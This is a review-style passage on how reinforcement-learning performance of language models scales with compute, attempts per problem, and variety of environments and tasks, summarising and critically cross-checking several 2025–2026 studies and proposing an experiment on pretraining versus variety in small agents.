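On maths problems that the model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, making more attempts per problem during training mainly made its success more consistent. On problems that it initially solved at most about 6% of the time, more attempts mainly increased its coverage, the share of problems it could solve at least once in several tries. Coverage also improved on problems that the model had failed 128 times in a row, although its average score on them fell. These gains don't necessarily show that the model learned new skills, because 128 attempts can miss a skill that it already had but rarely used successfully.

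### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) to study how performance rises during this training. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a collection of about 53,000 maths problems. They kept 1,000 of the problems out of training and regularly measured the share of correct answers on them. The results followed

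R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R is the share of correct answers, C is compute and R₀ is the starting score. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In the longest run, B was about 1.7. With that value, the model has made 2% of its possible gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50% at C_mid and 98% at ten times C_mid.

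An ordinary power law gave a much worse forecast. Fitted to the longest run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted a ceiling of 100%, while the saturating curve predicted 64.5%. The run levelled off near 65%. The two formulas are almost the same at high compute, where the saturating curve approaches its ceiling A as a power law, but they differ earlier in training, where the power law fits poorly. Khatri and colleagues left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits, much as Hilton and colleagues left out the very beginning of training.

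They extended the curve from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 16,000 to 45,000 for a larger one. Both forecasts were accurate, but they reached only 2 and 2.8 times the compute used in the fits. Each forecast also covered the rest of a run already under way, whereas Zheng and colleagues predicted new runs with different network sizes and settings. A constant learning rate made forecasting easier, because scores partway through a run did not depend on its planned length.

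A larger model had a much higher ceiling. Longer answers and larger batches also raised the ceiling but slowed progress at first, so a researcher who compared short runs would have chosen the wrong settings. More precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in an early version of the training method. Other choices, such as how the processors divided the work of writing answers and updating the model, mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

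However, a change that raises the ceiling in one method may not do so in another. When Khatri and colleagues removed components one at a time from their final method, the ceilings stayed within 2 percentage points of each other, about the variation they expected between repeated runs. The steepness, B, changed more. For example, going back to an older training loss lowered it from 2.01 to 1.77.

The smooth curves also come from methods that the researchers chose for stability. Their initial method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of answers exceeded the length limit. A curve fitted before that point would not have predicted the later results.

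Joint training on maths and code produced a smooth curve for each subject. But in runs with small batches, performance on other tests stagnated while the score on the 1,000 held-out problems kept rising. The problems also required no interaction beyond giving an answer, and the fitted curve has no term for the number of environments.

### Dividing attempts among problems

Cheng and colleagues studied how to spend a fixed number of attempts. They write the total as

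C = B_p × n × M

where B_p is the number of problems in each update, n is the number of attempts at each problem and M is the number of updates. They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using about 120,000 GPU-hours.

The best number of attempts per problem, n, increased with the total budget and then levelled off. When each update used 32 of the easier problems, 512 attempts per problem worked best at the largest budgets, and 2,048 did no better. The best n levelled off sooner on harder problems, probably because many of the extra attempts went to problems that the model never solved. The best n was also smaller with 500 training problems than with 6,000, because the model overfitted.

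The pattern was less regular when the researchers fixed the number of attempts in each update, B_p × n. The best n rose smoothly with the number of updates on easier problems but changed direction on harder ones. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model first needs many attempts per problem to find any success, then more problems to avoid overfitting to the few it can solve, and later more attempts per problem again. A rule fitted to the first stage would predict the wrong n for the second.

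Their models also suffered from interference. The success rate fell to near zero on some problems that the model initially solved at least 30% of the time. Using more attempts per problem spread the gains more evenly. Training only on the hardest problems made the model much worse at easier ones, but mixing in some easier problems largely prevented this. The effect resembles ray interference in small agents, so pretraining does not remove the problem.

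The fitting method hides some of this irregularity. Cheng and colleagues kept only the points at which a run beat every earlier result, then fitted a curve that could never fall, so setbacks within individual runs don't appear.

### Environments, tasks and repeated attempts

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of variety more directly. They trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to use software tools, and varied the number of environments, tasks and repeated attempts separately. Their measure of loss was

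L = −log p

where p is the success rate on held-out tasks, with a minimum of 1% so that L stays finite. Krajewski and colleagues used the same transformation for language-model test scores. For each quantity D, He and colleagues fitted a power law plus a constant:

L = K·D^(−α) + L_∞

The removable loss is L − L_∞. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model on maths and code:

| What varied | Range | Exponent α | Removable loss left after a 32-fold increase |
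|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 8 to 256 | 0.41 | 24% |
| Tasks | 320 to 10,240 | 0.26 | 41% |
| Attempts at each task in each environment | 1 to 32 | 0.11 | 68% |
| Content only | 8 to 256 seeds | 0.07 | 78% |

An environment counted as new only if it differed in its tools, the form of its internal state, the effects of actions or how it checked success. For example, one Python environment kept variables between steps and another did not. The last row of the table is a placebo test, in which only the content changed, such as the starting state. This change helped less than repeated attempts.

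The experiment separates the effect of variety from that of practice unusually well. In the environment and task sweeps, every model trained on 256,000 combinations of a task and an environment, with eight attempts at each, so the gain from more environments can't come from more total practice. It can't come from more practice in each environment either, because a model with 8 environments practised 32,000 combinations in each, while a model with 256 practised only 1,000.

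The exponent was largest for environments and smallest for repeated attempts in all 21 combinations of model, training algorithm and subject. On maths and code, the 4-billion-parameter model had exponents of 0.38 for environments, 0.23 for the third factor and 0.10 for repeated attempts. The 14-billion-parameter model had 0.43, 0.27 and 0.12. Larger models may benefit slightly more from variety, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

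The quantities also interact, much as environments and reward functions did in ColorGrid. With few environments, adding tasks brought almost no improvement. A law with a separate term for each kind of variety would also need an interaction term to capture this.

Each fit used only six points over five doublings. When the researchers extended the sweep to cover 4 to 384 environments, the slope on logarithmic axes fell steadily from 0.44 to 0.36. They claim only that the order of the exponents is reliable, not their exact values.

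### New worlds and new structure

The maths and code environments all belong to what He and colleagues call a single world, a server that runs Python. A new world is a different software repository, application or website, while a new structure changes the tools or rules within a world. The exponent of 0.41 therefore measures only the effect of adding new structures.

To compare the two, the researchers kept the total number of environments at 64 and moved part of the budget from variants of one world to new worlds:

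| Worlds × variants of each | Software repair | Applications | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 64 | 18.0% | 28.1% | 24.0% |
| 2 × 32 | 22.4% | 32.8% | 28.5% |
| 4 × 16 | 25.2% | 35.6% | 31.3% |
| 8 × 8 | 26.1% | 36.5% | Not tested |

A joint fit to these success rates gave an exponent of 0.44 for worlds and 0.28 for structure. The structure exponent is close to the exponent for tasks, so in these subjects the advantage of new environments over new tasks comes mainly from new worlds. The software result is also good evidence of transfer, because the test used none of the training repositories, whereas the website test reused the training sites.

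The gains shrank with each doubling of worlds, partly because each doubling also halved the number of variants. Eight worlds are too few to show how far the trend continues. The program that generated the environments could make only 384 distinct structures in each subject, so researchers would have to design new kinds of variation to go beyond that.

### Do the published figures agree?

He and colleagues also fitted their budget rule to small runs of the two smaller models, then used it to predict the success rate of the 14-billion-parameter model at four times the largest budget in the fit. The rule predicted 51.7%, and the measured rate was 51.3%. When almost all of the same budget went to repeated attempts, a model reached 42.9%. This comparison is evidence that variety helps, and it doesn't depend on the fitted rule.

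However, some of their other figures are hard to reconcile with the law. In a preliminary sweep with the 8-billion-parameter model on maths and code, success rose from 28.1% with 64 environments to 31.2% with 256, an 8% fall in L. The slopes reported for the main sweep imply a fall of about 41% over the same range, which would have raised success to about 47%. Different settings for tasks and attempts are unlikely to explain the gap, because reducing both to a quarter of their usual values lowered the environment exponent only to 0.36.

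The preliminary sweep doesn't show the same ordering either. Increasing environments eightfold, from 64 to 512, added 3.4 percentage points, while increasing tasks eightfold, from about 2,600 to 20,500, added 3.3.

The forecast has a similar problem. With the published constants and the model's size in billions of parameters, the formula gives a success rate of about 35% for the large run, not 51.7%. The researchers may have used different constants for the forecast, but they do not list them.

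Their rule for dividing a budget is also inconsistent with their cost formula, which adds up terms proportional to the number of environments, the number of tasks, the number of attempts and the model size. Under the rule, none of these grows faster than the budget to the power 0.34, so with 32 times the budget, each would grow at most 3.2-fold. The total cost would then also grow at most 3.2-fold, not 32-fold.

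Because of these discrepancies, the exponents are less reliable than their narrow error ranges suggest. The direct comparisons are stronger evidence, especially the experiment that replaced variants with new worlds, because it showed higher success rates with new worlds without relying on a fitted formula.

### Few environments and unseen games

Results depend on more than the number of environments. In *ENVFACTORY*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to find real online services, write working copies of them and test the code. They built 85 environments with 842 tools, then produced 1,622 examples for imitation and 953 for reinforcement learning. They report improvements of up to 15% on BFCLv3, a test of tool use, and better results than projects that often had five times as many environments.

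With an exponent of 0.41, five times as many environments should cut the removable loss by about half. Xu and colleagues got better results with fewer environments, so realistic environments or better training examples may matter more than a large difference in the number of environments. The projects differed in too many ways to identify the cause.

The effects of small increases in the number of environments are also hard to measure. Even if performance followed the power law exactly, with the same exponent, going from 50 environments to 75 would cut the removable loss by 15%, and going from 75 to 85 would cut what remained by only 5%.

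Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer to different games in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. Their method, ORBIT, trains a language model on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. The model plays each game three times in a row and can see its earlier attempts. It earns reward for each success, so it can benefit from gathering information in the first attempt. AdA learned to adapt across trials similarly.

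The researchers then tested the model on mazes and on Mastermind, a game of guessing a hidden sequence. Without further training, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and did much better than a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues also report consistent gains with model size, but tested only three sizes (4, 8 and 14 billion parameters).

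The two tests differ in how closely they resemble the training games. Mastermind is similar to Wordle, since in both the player uses structured feedback to guess a hidden sequence, but no training game is as similar to mazes. A pretrained model may also have read about Mastermind and mazes, so a game it hasn't seen in reinforcement learning may still be familiar.

### What carries over to small agents?

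The results on interference, unstable methods and misleading short runs probably apply to small agents too, since the same problems appear in agents trained from scratch. The exponents are much less likely to apply.

In the placebo test, adding content helped He and colleagues' model very little, while Procgen agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close their generalisation gap. A pretrained model has already seen a vast range of content, so it may need fewer new examples of the same kind. The comparison is not exact, because the placebo test still included 10,240 different tasks.

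The loss measure L also works best for models that already succeed some of the time. Because He and colleagues treat any success rate below 1% as 1%, an improvement from 0.001% to 0.9% would leave L unchanged. An agent trained from scratch may spend much of its training in that range.

The tasks also differ in length. Attempts in He and colleagues' study averaged 3.4 steps in maths and code and 18.2 in software repair. An agent in Craftax may need hundreds of correct decisions before it reaches a new floor, which makes it harder to work out which decisions led to a reward.

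### Separating pretraining from variety

Researchers could train two copies of the same transformer in XLand-MiniGrid, one pretrained on text and the other starting from random parameters. Both would receive the grid as text and choose among the same six actions, so the untrained copy would not have to learn to write. The researchers would train separate agents on 8, 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 rule sets of equal difficulty, with the same total number of interactions, and test every agent on the same unseen rule sets. Some training tasks would need to be easy enough for random actions to succeed occasionally.

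If the loss fell with the same exponent for both copies but stayed lower for the pretrained one, pretraining would mainly give the agent a head start. Different exponents would mean that pretraining changes how much an agent gains from variety, so researchers could not use the exponents for language models to forecast the progress of small agents.

A third group could start from random parameters and imitate recorded play until it succeeded as often as the pretrained model did before reinforcement learning. If it improved as fast as the pretrained model from there, the main benefit of pretraining would be early success. If it still improved more slowly, knowledge from text would probably matter as well. The researchers could check this by replacing the names of objects and actions with invented words, which would leave the rules unchanged but make it harder for the pretrained model to use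 what it had learned from text.
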